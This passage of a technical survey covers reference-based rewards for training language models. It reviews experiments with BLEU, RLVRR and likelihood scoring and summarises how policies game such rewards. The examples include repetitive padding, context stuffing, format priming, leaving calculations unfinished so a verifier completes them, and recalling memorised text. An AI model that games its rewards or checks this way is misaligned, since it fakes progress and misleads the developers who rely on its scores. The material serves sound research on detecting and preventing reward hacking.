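Later researchers looked for better rewards. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggests that ROUGE's flaws grow when researchers use it both to train a model and to evaluate it. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), three people rated summaries of 20 articles and clearly preferred those from a model trained with a learned reward. Six of the 20 summaries from the ROUGE-trained model contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the model trained with the learned reward. *EAPO* (2026) still uses ROUGE, but combines it with a format check, a neural measure of relevance and a judge's score.

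### Why BLEU agreed with people's preferences

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked how often people prefer the response with the higher BLEU score when comparing two responses to the same request.

They took about 900 such pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. The site has no reference answers, so they had other language models write some. With five references for each request, the preferred response had the higher BLEU score 74.2% of the time. A reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the preferred response higher 76.7% of the time, and one with 27 billion did so 77.6% of the time, though the paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger model. Always choosing the longer response was right 65.1% of the time.

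Part of the explanation is that a strong model's answer contains things that people look for. One user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The reference gave 6.1 billion under a heading for each language. The better response had the same figure and language labels, while the other gave wrong numbers. Their BLEU scores were 0.18 and 0.10. Both are low, but BLEU only had to rank the better response higher.

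Length also contributes, since neither BLEU's brevity penalty nor its word matching reached high agreement alone. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code but did badly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look very different.

However, the models that wrote these responses were not trained to raise their BLEU scores. As the ROUGE summaries showed, agreement on existing text does not guarantee that BLEU will remain a good guide once a policy starts optimizing it.

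### Training on BLEU

For the training experiment, Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts with reference responses from *Tulu 3*, mostly for writing tasks. They kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model's responses had the lowest BLEU scores. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, and GRPO reinforced the higher-scoring ones.

The table gives averages over four benchmarks of general requests, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The Llama model had some supervised fine-tuning before the comparison.

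| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| 8-billion-parameter reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

BLEU worked nearly as well as a reward model that takes up to 48 times as long to score a response. Random rewards barely changed the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the improvement came from BLEU. The responses did not collapse as the summaries had. Chang and colleagues attribute this to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. Modern pretrained models also rarely write strings of broken fragments, so training has few of them to reinforce.

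On all three models, one of the two versions of supervised fine-tuning beat the BLEU reward, using the same references and without generating eight responses to every prompt. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between the two methods is completely fair, but these averages give little reason to prefer a BLEU reward to supervised fine-tuning.

Other results favour BLEU more. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with BLEU scored higher for factual accuracy than those trained with a reward model or supervised fine-tuning on two of three question sets. On the third, it scored about the same as the model trained with a reward model. On WildBench's creative tasks, it scored 66.7, compared with 67.2 for the model trained with a reward model and 60.4 for the one given a single pass of supervised fine-tuning.

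Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of responses without knowing which model had written each one. One judged the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good as that of the model trained with a reward model in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. The second co-author preferred the reward-model-trained model's response in the remaining 47.5%, and may have preferred it more often than the BLEU-trained model's, since the 52.5% includes ties.

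Training on harder prompts produced better results. In runs with 1,000 prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts, 40.7 on a random selection and 33.4 on the easiest, which is slightly below its untrained score. Making the policy reason before it answered lowered the average from 45.3 to 38.6, so for general requests, a chain of thought did not help it get closer to the reference in a way that judges valued.

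### Rewarding key content and style separately

BLEU gives "the" as much weight as "storm". *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, a paper from Huawei, tries to reward only the parts of a reference that matter. Its method, RLVRR, prepares each prompt as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes the reference responses, three for each prompt.
2. It reads the question alone and lists the key points that an answer should cover.
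3. For each key point, it picks keywords of one or two words from each reference. They make up about 15% of the text.
4. It writes three to six short programs that test style, such as whether the length, the number of paragraphs and the use of headings are close to the reference's. It gives each test a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
5. The researchers run these checks on the reference itself and discard the example if both its content and its style score below 0.7.

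During training, no model has to read the response. For each key point, a program lists the keywords in the order in which they occur, including repeats, and compares the list with the one from the reference:

content score = longest common series ÷ length of the longer list

The content reward is the average over the key points, using the best-matching reference for each. The style reward is the total weight of the tests that the response passes. The final reward is the average of the two.

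If the reference's keywords are "storm", "coast road" and "three days", a response that mentions each once, in that order, scores 1. A response that runs through the whole list twice scores 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5, so repetition lowers the score. When the Huawei researchers instead rewarded the share of keywords present, ignoring order and repetition, the policy padded its responses and its average benchmark score fell from 31.1 to 17.8. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure with a reward for covering the points in human critiques.

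In the storm example, keyword scoring still ranks the false near-copy above the paraphrase. The near-copy contains "storm" and "coast road" in the right order, so it scores 0.67. The paraphrase contains "three days" and "coast road" but in the wrong order, so it scores 0.33. Adding a second reference with the keywords "bad weather", "coast road" and "three days" raises the paraphrase to 0.67, the same score as the near-copy. Keyword scoring reduces the penalty for rewording the rest of a sentence, but not for replacing or reordering the keywords.

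### How RLVRR compares

The researchers trained on 10,000 prompts and averaged the results of five tests of general requests and instruction following. GPT-4.1-mini judged responses on four of the tests, one of which also used rules.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
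| Supervised fine-tuning, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| BLEU reward | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| Judge with a rubric | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

RLVRR came first on all three models, and its checks added only 0.7% to the running time of each training step. Its lead over supervised fine-tuning on ten times as many examples was only 0.6 to 1.5 points, though the paper calls it substantial. Its effect on other abilities is a stronger argument for RLVRR. Supervised fine-tuning on the larger set lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 66.8 to 60.4, while RLVRR raised it to 67.9.

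BLEU did much worse here than in Chang and colleagues' experiments, and even made the Llama model worse. The Huawei researchers picked their prompts at random instead of selecting hard ones, which had made a big difference before, so BLEU can probably do better than this.

Removing the content reward lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average from 31.1 to 18.1, while removing the style reward instead lowered it to 28.3. Using one reference instead of three lowered it by only 0.4 points. When a program chose the keywords at random, excluding common function words, the average was still 27.0, more than three points above BLEU's. GPT-4o-mini's choice of keywords therefore explains only part of RLVRR's lead over BLEU.

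RLVRR also combined well with mathematics training. A model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems with a match reward and 5,000 open-ended prompts with RLVRR averaged 51.9 on mathematics tests and 30.7 on open-ended tests. A model trained on 10,000 mathematics problems alone had the same mathematics score but scored only 22.6 on the open-ended tests.

Rewarding a model for resembling a reference could make its responses more alike, so the researchers sampled five responses to each prompt and calculated Self-BLEU, which measures how much their wording overlaps. Lower scores mean more variety. The model trained with RLVRR scored 24.0, the one trained with a reward model 23.9, and the developers' own instruction-tuned model 23.7, so RLVRR's wording seems about as varied as that of the usual alternatives. Self-BLEU compares only wording, so it can't show whether five differently phrased stories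 share a plot.

The paper calls these rewards verifiable, and the checks follow fixed rules, but GPT-4o-mini produced the key points, keywords, style tests and weights, as well as the answers from which most of them came. Because these judgements are made before training, the policy has no judge to exploit, but any mistakes stay in place. If the reference gives a wrong date and the date becomes a keyword, training rewards every response that repeats it.

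### Who wrote the reference

Chang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on references from different writers, using the 1,000 hardest prompts each time.

| Source of the references | Average score |
|---|---|
| *Tulu 3* collection | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

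People wrote nearly half of the responses in the larger *Tulu 3* pool, and language models wrote the rest. This mixture did best, although the experiment cannot show whether the human writing was the reason.

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked highest of these models on Chatbot Arena, but training with its references barely changed the policy's score (34.3), probably because the references were too long. They averaged about 670 tokens, and the training code cut the policy's responses off at 512. Even a 512-token response would have lost about a quarter of its score to the brevity penalty, so the policy had a strong incentive to write as much as possible. Llama is a far weaker model, yet its references worked almost as well as Claude's. A good reference also seems to need to suit the policy and the similarity measure.

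In some comparisons from the RLVRR experiments, the choice of model that wrote the references affected scores more than the training method did. When Llama3-70B-Instruct replaced GPT-4o-mini as the source of references and checks, RLVRR's average fell from 31.1 to 28.9, and the average for supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples fell from 30.5 to 28.3. Both methods dropped 2.2 points, while the gap between them was 0.6 points with either model.

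This makes much of the training a form of distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Held-out text was originally appealing because people had already written the answers. Here, a developer pays for a model to write them, and the policy learns to choose and arrange content as that model would. The test scores may partly reflect this similarity to the model, because the judge in the RLVRR experiments came from the same company as the model that wrote the references. Imitation can also be a weak way to teach reasoning. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026), a reward for word overlap with a larger model's reasoning taught multi-step reasoning less well than a reward based on known links between medical facts.

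An exact copy of the reference gets the highest similarity score, so the policy gets no extra reward for writing something better. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) encountered this limit in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* with models that already followed instructions well. Their references were Reddit answers, passages from web documents and responses from text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model. GPT-4 graded the results from 1 to 5.

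| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| BERTScore reward (embedding similarity) | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the references | 2.57 | 2.59 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.74 | 3.98 |

Both similarity rewards made the models worse. The references are a more likely cause than the similarity measures, because supervised fine-tuning on the same texts also made the models worse, and Chang and colleagues had trained successfully with BERTScore on better references. PrefBERT, the one reference-based reward that helped, is a small network that takes the reference and the response as input and predicts how highly a person would rate the response. It can give a high score to a response that differs from the reference, but only by reintroducing a learned judgement of quality.

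## How a model can raise these rewards without predicting or writing better

A policy can make correct predictions without learning to reason about the text, so a high reward can be misleading even when the check works. Dong and colleagues argue that a rule-based reward leaves little room for reward hacking because it contains no learned model of quality for a policy to exploit. This is a good argument that the check is hard to exploit, but it doesn't show that the policy has learned to reason.

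### A correct check can reward the wrong thing

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) distinguishes two sources of reward hacking. A learned reward model may give a poor answer a high score because of features such as style or length. A check on the final answer may be accurate but incomplete, because it doesn't test whether the reasoning was sound.

Three policies could all predict " only" after "for three days the shop sold". One infers from the closed road that there is no salt or bread. Another memorized the paragraph during pretraining. A third ignores the story and predicts the word that most often follows "the shop sold". The program correctly gives all three a reward of 1.

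Dong and colleagues criticise the reward in *Quiet-STaR* because a thought can raise the probability of the next token simply by repeating that token. They give no experiment to support this. The policy can't see the hidden token, so it still has to predict the token correctly for this to work. Such a thought contains no reasoning, but a match reward doesn't require reasoning either.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that verifiable rewards may encourage models to guess an answer and test it instead of deriving it. A policy that can't derive an answer does better by guessing and testing than by giving up, and a correct guess earns the same reward as a proper derivation. The paper presents this as a conjecture and doesn't test it with a training experiment. The risk is greatest when there are few possible answers. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*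 (2026) points out that a policy can earn rewards by chance on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Its chain of thought may still look plausible, so reading the reasoning won't reliably expose the shortcut.

### An audit of likelihood scoring

A policy may also be able to raise a probability-based reward without predicting better, because its own text goes into the scorer's prompt. Ranard (2026), in *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, measured how much a scorer's predictions improve for reasons other than a good forecast.

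The main test used 1,363 equations from 138 recent physics and mathematics papers. Ranard cut each equation near the middle. A model such as GPT-5.5 read the preceding 10,000 characters and the start of the equation, then forecast the rest. The scorer, a separate model, received a prompt in two parts:

1. the start of the equation, completed with the forecast and labelled "First equation"
2. the start of the equation again, labelled "Same equation"

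The scorer then assigned a probability to each token of the true ending. If the forecast was right, the scorer only had to copy it.

A forecast can be useful without matching the original exactly. In a small demonstration, the true ending was X + A + B, and Ranard inserted different forecasts. The table gives the average log-probability per token, as scored by Qwen3-8B. In the last column, token log-probabilities below −2 are counted as −2.

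| Forecast | Uncapped | Capped at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| X + A + B | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| X + B + A | −0.71 | −0.41 |
| X + Y | −3.24 | −0.90 |
| None | −3.31 | −1.54 |

Ranard used the cap because a nearly correct forecast makes the scorer very confident, so a single place where the actual text differs from the forecast gets a huge penalty. Forecasts from the small model GPT-5.4 nano scored better than the same amount of text copied from the paper when the cap was used, but worse when it wasn't.

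The cap could cause trouble in training, however, because it limits the penalty for overconfidence. Suppose the next symbol is A in 90% of such equations and B in the other 10%. A scorer that assigns exactly those probabilities averages a capped score of 0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.295. A scorer that is practically certain of A averages −0.2. A policy could therefore earn more by presenting its best guess as certain than by expressing its actual uncertainty.

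### Copying the context and priming the format

In the equation test, the scorer sees much less of the paper than the policy does. The policy could exploit this by filling its forecast with nearby text, whose symbols are likely to recur in the equation. Ranard calls this context stuffing. In format priming, another shortcut, the policy writes text that prepares the scorer for the right kind of content but contains no information about the specific equation. The generic advice in Gurung and Lapata's chapter plans probably worked in a similar way.

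To estimate how much these shortcuts could raise the reward, Ranard compared GPT-5.5's forecasts with several controls. For the strongest control, Ranard fine-tuned the scorer to predict endings from the preceding text alone, then tested it on other papers. Fine-tuning can change millions of weights, so it should provide most of the benefit of adding any generic text to the prompt.

| What the scorer had | Gain per token, capped |
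|---|---|
| No forecast | 0 |
| Preceding text, about as long as a forecast | 0.096 |
| Three times as much preceding text | 0.164 |
| Fine-tuning on preceding text alone | 0.200 |
| GPT-5.5's forecast | 0.298 |
| The true ending | 0.569 |

The fine-tuning result covers 220 equations, and the other results cover 731. On the same 220 equations, GPT-5.5's forecasts beat the fine-tuned scorer by 0.082, so they contained information about the endings. But this control achieved about 70% of their gain without any forecast. GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts did not beat the control, so their smaller gains could have come entirely from context and format.

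Simple copying may raise the reward less than the table suggests. For the two rows with preceding text, the scorer read the text straight through, without the two-part prompt. A policy could only put copied text where the forecast normally goes, and when Ranard tried this in a pilot, it didn't help.

Longer passages of mixed prose and equations were more vulnerable. Forecasts helped mainly with the first tokens of the hidden passage, and a scorer fine-tuned on context was harder to beat. Ranard therefore also fine-tuned a scorer to use forecasts in the intended format. A developer could do this before training and then freeze the scorer, so that format priming would raise the policy's reward less. This scorer beat the context-only one only with the cap, and most clearly on short stretches of text.

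Ranard stresses that nobody trained a policy against this reward. The forecasts came from models that were only told to continue the equation, whereas reinforcement learning would reinforce any text that raised the score. A trained policy might mix a real forecast with phrases that suit a particular scorer, or find strange strings that no natural fine-tuning would imitate, and the controls cover neither possibility.

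### Likelihood inflation

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained policies with a likelihood reward, given when the policy's own response was probable. The reward involved no held-out text.

The prompts combined a request with constraints that a program could check. When the reward covered only the constraints, Qwen3-1.7B learned to neglect the request. One prompt asked it to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. It answered "config", which the program correctly marked as satisfying the constraint.

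The researchers then tried to protect quality with a bonus. A frozen copy of the original model measured how probable the response was, given the request without its constraints:

bonus = 0.1 × e^(average log-probability per token)

A response received the bonus only if it satisfied at least one constraint. GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality from 1 to 10.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Log-probability per token | Tokens per response |
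|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Constraints and likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Constraints and bounded likelihood | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

With the bonus, average log-probability rose from −1.50 to −0.68 while quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The responses became long and repetitive. The share of two-token sequences in a response that were distinct fell from 71% before training to 18% afterwards.

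Repetition raises a reward based on average log-probability because a language model assigns a phrase a higher probability once it has seen it a few times. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5. If the policy adds 200 tokens of repetition at −0.1 each, the average rises to (−150 − 20) ÷ 300 = −0.57, even though the added tokens contain nothing new.

The bonus grew only from roughly 0.02 to 0.05, while the constraint reward can reach 1. But when several attempts satisfy the same constraints, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and GRPO's rescaling can turn that small difference into a large difference in advantage.

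Training on constraints alone had already reduced quality to 2.16, so the bonus does not fully explain the low score. In effect, the bonus replaced answers that were too short to be useful with long, repetitive ones.

The last row of the table shows CALIF, the remedy that Yoon and colleagues propose. Before training, the original model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The likelihoods of these two answers usually set a lower and an upper bound. A response whose likelihood falls between the bounds gets a fixed bonus if it satisfies any constraint. A response below the lower bound gets only the constraint reward, and one above the upper bound gets nothing. Without the upper bound, quality fell to 3.51 and responses grew to 780 tokens.

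This protection comes with a smaller gain in constraint satisfaction. Across five model setups, CALIF kept average quality at 4.59, slightly above the original 4.51, while training on constraints alone lowered it to 2.96. CALIF raised constraint satisfaction by 7.7 points, compared with 18.0 for training on constraints alone.

A policy can't use the same trick when the reward is the likelihood of held-out text, because the author has already fixed the words being scored. But it is still risky to let the policy control any text that affects a likelihood score, such as the plan in next-chapter prediction or the response in *OPERA*. Freezing the scorer prevented neither likelihood inflation here nor generic plans in next-chapter prediction.

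### Frozen scorers and scorers that follow the policy

*NOVER* regularly updates its scorer to keep it close to the policy, partly to prevent reward hacking. The argument is that the policy's thoughts change during training, so a scorer frozen at the start may become a poor measure of which thoughts help the current policy.

In an experiment without these updates or the efficiency reward, training failed in two ways. The reasoning either grew into long, garbled text or shrank to little more than a keyword naming the subject of the question. Updating the scorer made these failures much less common, although the reasoning still occasionally grew long and garbled. The full method, which also includes the efficiency reward and gives no reasoning reward to badly formatted responses, kept training stable for more than 200,000 steps.

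The frozen scorer may not have been the only cause. *NOVER*'s perplexity formula favors longer thoughts, which would explain why explosions still occurred after the researchers began updating the scorer. Their evidence is a plot of response lengths, which can show a breakdown but not whether the reward still picks out good reasoning.

If the scorer is updated along with the policy, it can learn the reference answers while the thoughts get no better. In Meta's experiments on long answers, the thoughts almost disappeared. A changing scorer also makes it hard to compare rewards from different stages of training. This matters less within a single GRPO update, since the same scorer rates all the attempts in a group.

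Freezing the scorer keeps the scale fixed, so the policy can raise its score only through the text it supplies. But the scorer's quirks also stay fixed for the whole run, which gives training time to reinforce text that exploits them. Gurung and Lapata chose a frozen scorer partly because their training code already kept a copy of the original model in memory to limit how far the policy drifted.

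The lag in *RLP*'s baseline is meant to limit reward hacking. But the baseline cancels out within each group of thoughts, so it can't discourage a shortcut in one of them.

### Persuading a comparison model

In a generative comparison, where a language model compares meanings, the policy may be able to influence the decision without making a better prediction.

*NOVER* reports this problem on questions from WebInstruct. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 20.7% before training, with three alternative rewards. One used a verifier trained to compare answers. This reward raised the score to 30.0%, but the policy learned to mislead the verifier by writing the first steps of a solution and leaving the calculation unfinished. The verifier would complete the calculation itself and then mark the answer as correct.

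The other two rewards came from Gemini 2.0 Flash. With lenient instructions, it accepted vague ideas in place of precise answers, and the policy's accuracy fell to 3.8%. With strict instructions, it gave few rewards and the policy scored 21.6%, while a smaller model failed to train at all. The policy scored 36.6% with *NOVER*'s own reward. However, *NOVER* argues for training without a verifier, and in other experiments on short answers a verifier worked about as well as probability rewards. The failures are real, but they probably depend on the prompts and the training setup.

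Li and colleagues' looser comparison rule for whole sentences may have a similar weakness, since a short, vague opening is safer than a detailed one and earns the same reward. They report no such behaviour. Responses grew longer after the change, but their length included the reasoning, so the predictions themselves could still have become vaguer.

Ranard cites another warning from dialogue research. When Gandhi and colleagues trained a policy with a judge's scores, the scores rose but people's actual next replies became less probable.

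### Rewarding recall

A policy may predict a passage correctly because the text appeared in its pretraining data. The policy learns nothing from GRPO if every attempt recalls the hidden words. Training is more harmful when only some attempts recall them, because it reinforces whatever the policy wrote before the recall, whether or not that writing helped.

When the reward is a likelihood gain, the effect of memorisation depends on which model has memorised the text. A scorer that has memorised a chapter already predicts it well, so a plan can't help much. But if only the policy has memorised the text, it can quote it in its plan. In Ranard's test, supplying the true ending gained almost twice as much as GPT-5.5's forecasts, so training would strongly reward such quoting. Using a copy of the policy as the scorer should reduce the risk, since both models start out having memorised the same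 texts.

Dong and colleagues say that reasoning before each token promotes understanding instead of memorisation. However, their training and test problems came from the same collection, which was drawn from public websites, including the wiki and forum of Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics-competition community. The starting model may have already seen those pages.

Their selection of difficult tokens makes recall a less likely explanation, because a model is usually confident about text it has memorised. A small model selected the training tokens, though, and the larger policy may have memorised text that the small model had not. For testing, they selected tokens using the original policy's own uncertainty, and that policy directly predicted only about a fifth of the hard tokens. Verbatim memory therefore can't account for most of them, although reasoning might still help a model recall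 text it has partly memorised.

Li and colleagues removed test questions from the training text, which makes their test scores more trustworthy. But their policy still trained on Wikipedia pages and scientific papers, many of which it had probably seen in pretraining, so it could earn reward by recalling the text instead of predicting it.

Using recent text is a more direct remedy. Gurung and Lapata used novels from 2024 or later. The Llama model that prepared their notes had a knowledge cut-off of December 2023, so it should not have been trained on the books. The Qwen models that wrote the plans came out during 2024, so publication dates alone do not rule out that their training data included some of the books, but the researchers found little evidence that it did. Ranard also chose recent papers, and the examples printed with the benchmark date from April 2026, a month before the benchmark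 appeared.

A date cut-off gives up much of the advantage of ordinary text, its abundance, because it excludes almost everything written before the policy's pretraining ended. Each new model moves the date forward. New documents also repeat old material. A physics paper published after the cut-off may restate a famous equation that the policy has memorized.

### Shortcuts and remedies for each reward

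In the table, "conjectured" means that the evidence is an argument or a measurement made without training a policy on that reward.

| Reward | Shortcut | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Recalling memorised text | Text newer than the policy; uncertain tokens | Conjectured |
| Exact match | Guessing without sound reasoning | Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer | Conjectured in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* |
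| Likelihood of held-out text | Generic advice | Subtracting the gain on an unrelated text | Seen in training by Gurung and colleagues; benefit of the remedy to finished chapters untested |
| Likelihood of held-out text | Copying context or priming the format | Context controls; a scorer already tuned to the format | Conjectured; Ranard measured the possible gains without training |
| Likelihood of held-out text | Garbled or almost empty reasoning | Updating the scorer; rewarding efficient reasoning | Seen in training by *NOVER*'s developers |
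| Likelihood of the policy's own response | Repetition | An upper bound on likelihood | Seen in training by Yoon and colleagues; the bound restored quality |
| Choice | Elimination or lucky guesses | More options and stronger distractors | Seen in training by Guo and colleagues; ten options instead of two cut spurious rewards from 24% to 10% |
| Overlap | Fragments that share words with the reference | Adding ordinary next-word training | Seen in training by Paulus and colleagues; the remedy restored readability |
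| Overlap | Near-copies with a false detail | More references; checks on key facts | Conjectured from how the scores work |
| Generative comparison | Vague or unfinished answers | Stricter instructions | Seen in training by *NOVER*'s developers; strictness made rewards too rare |
| Generative comparison | Short, vague openings that match the original | Requiring specific content | Conjectured for the rule used by Li and colleagues |

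## What a good response needs that matching a reference does not reward

A policy can earn these rewards without gaming them and still give poor responses, because the rewards measure closeness to an existing text. A good response should be true, suit the person who asked and do no harm. In creative work it should also contain something new, and two equally good responses may be nothing alike. A reference-based reward can encourage truth, fit and safety if the reference has them, but it tends to discourage originality whatever the reference contains. Judges and rubrics can reward all of these properties, but policies learn to get high scores from them without giving better responses.

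### Five properties and three kinds of reward

In the table, "likelihood" means the rewards that score only the reference answer, not the policy's own.

| Property | Exact match | Likelihood | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Rewards it if the author was right, penalises it if not | Same as exact match | Same, but barely penalises a small false detail |
| Fit to the person asking | Ignores it unless the author considered it | Ignores it unless the author considered it | Penalises changes to a general-purpose answer |
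| Originality | Penalises it | Penalises plans for anything the author did not write | Penalises it |
| A second good answer | Penalises it | Ignores the answer, penalises reasoning that leads away from the reference | Penalises it, less so with several references |
| Avoidance of harm | Penalises it if the reference is harmful | Penalises it if the reference is harmful | Penalises it if the reference is harmful |

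Matching a reference does not reward truth when the reference is wrong. Suppose someone asks a health forum what to put on a burn, and the most popular reply is "Put butter on it straight away." First-aid guides recommend cool running water. If we hide the word "butter", a policy gets a match reward of 1 for predicting "butter" and 0 for predicting "water". Under a likelihood reward, reasoning that includes the first-aid advice makes the reply less probable, while reasoning that forum users love home remedies makes it more probable, so training reinforces the reasoning about forum users. More data doesn't help when a mistake is common. If 70% of replies recommend butter, predicting butter gets an average match reward of 0.7.

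An overlap reward trains the policy to recommend butter in its own response, and so does the supervised term in methods such as JEPO. A policy could instead learn what forum users say without treating it as true, and later training could teach it to give the correct advice.

A good response suits the person asking. Suppose a 70-year-old with a bad knee asks how to take up running, and the stored answer is a popular plan for beginners of any age. A better response would replace some of the running with walking and suggest seeing a doctor about the knee, but both changes would reduce its overlap with the stored answer. None of the three rewards compares the response with the request, so they can favour a suitable answer only if the original author wrote one. Many documents, such as encyclopedia articles, aren't written for a particular person.

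Matching a reference gives little reward for originality. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompts. When they read 50 of the pairs, they noticed that the preferred stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. One prompt asked for a story with a twist in 50 words or fewer. In the story with more upvotes, a singer pulls back velvet curtains, sings to a hall and bows to thunderous applause, then pours out some shampoo and washes her hair. If this story were the reference, an equally clever twist about something else would earn almost nothing. Twists also work by surprising readers, so the better the twist, the less any chain of thought can help predict it.

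A parent asks how to tell a five-year-old that the family's cat has died. The reference suggests reading a picture book about death together, but another good response might suggest burying the cat in the garden and letting the child choose a stone for the grave. Tan and colleagues' objection that one text can have many valid continuations applies even more strongly to whole responses. The reward that Xiao and colleagues proposed would give the burial response some credit only if the reasoning that leads to it also tends to lead to the picture book.

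*Avoidance of harm.* A reference reply can be accurate and still harmful. For example, someone might ask how to read a partner's messages without being noticed, and the top reply might name an app that does it. A refusal that explains its reasons shares almost no words with that reply, so an overlap reward scores it about as low as gibberish. A likelihood reward reinforces whatever reasoning makes the app's name more probable.

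### What a better choice of references can fix

A developer could leave out the burn and the messages, which are bad examples to train on. If doctors had written all the medical references, predicting them would require knowing which drugs interact, noticing that the patient mentioned one of them and working out what a careful doctor would say next. The reward would then favour truth, fit and safety without measuring them directly, because the doctors had already considered all three. In Gurung and Lapata's early tests, readers strongly preferred the real chapters to the generated ones, which suggests that published novels are good targets in this sense.

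Some evidence also suggests that reasoning matters for writing. *OPERA* replaced Qwen3-8B's chain of thought with one from a stronger model and let Qwen3-8B write the response. Its score on a set of creative writing prompts rose from 25.7 to between 26.3 and 31.8, depending on which model supplied the reasoning. Two of the three gains were under two points, and the stronger models may have supplied ideas as well as structure. Still, a reward that taught a policy to plan as well as those models would probably improve its writing.

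This argument works best for technical questions, where knowledge determines most of what an expert writes, and is weaker when the important part of a response is short. Suppose one token of a doctor's 200-token reply gives the dose. If the model works out the dose in its thought, that token's probability might rise from 0.3 to 0.9, which adds 1.10 to the log-probability of the reply. If the model thinks only about how doctors write politely and finish by suggesting an appointment, 40 tokens might each become 5% more probable, which adds 1.95. The likelihood reward is higher for the thought about manners, although a wrong dose could injure the patient. RLVRR's keywords let a developer give the dose more weight, but only if the reference states it correctly.

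Selecting references carefully also does not lead to reward for originality or for a different good answer, because even an excellent reference is a single text, and the policy loses reward for departing from it.

Training on excellent texts can make a model write worse. As a baseline, *POLARIS* fine-tuned its starting model on the same published short stories that it used for reinforcement learning. It scored stories with a rubric that subtracts points for faults, so totals can be negative. Human stories in the test set averaged 68.7, the starting model's stories 18.5, and the fine-tuned model's stories −60.6. The fine-tuned model also wrote far more than the prompts asked for. This was supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't directly test a prediction reward, but it shows that making good stories more probable, token by token, doesn't guarantee that a model will write good ones.

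*Writing-RL* (2025) rewards a draft when a judge prefers it to a reference. When the researchers used the best references they had, the policy's drafts almost never won early in training, and learning became unstable. A good reference may also need to be one that the policy can sometimes beat.

### Why the most probable text is not the best

Suppose that at each of 100 points in a text, an author chooses the obvious word 60% of the time and one particular less obvious word 40% of the time. The most probable text, which has the obvious word all 100 times, is about 11 million times as probable as any single text with 60 obvious words and 40 less obvious ones. But there are about 10²⁸ of these mixed texts, so authors write texts that look like them, and practically never one that looks like the most probable text.

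Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that searching for a language model's most probable continuation produced bland text that often repeated itself. In human text, by contrast, the probability the model assigned to each word kept rising and falling. To avoid bland, repetitive output, they sampled each token at random from the most probable ones, excluding the long tail of unlikely tokens.

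*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) called the problem the "likelihood trap". People's ratings of text rose with the probability a model assigned to it, up to a point, and then fell. This explains why likelihood can seem a good measure of quality when researchers compare ordinary responses, but fail when a policy pushes it to an extreme.

Both papers studied how to choose text from a trained model, but their findings also matter for training because match and probability rewards push the policy towards its most probable prediction. The repetitive responses in Yoon and colleagues' experiments probably had the same cause, since their bonus directly rewarded the policy for writing probable text.

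A log-probability reward avoids part of the problem because it trains the whole distribution instead of its peak. In the 100-choice example, the policy would learn to use the less obvious word about 40% of the time, as human authors do.

Matching the distribution of human writing also means matching its faults. If 70% of forum replies recommend butter for a burn, the ideal policy under a log-probability reward recommends butter 70% of the time. This reward can preserve variety, but it can't favor better replies over more common ones.

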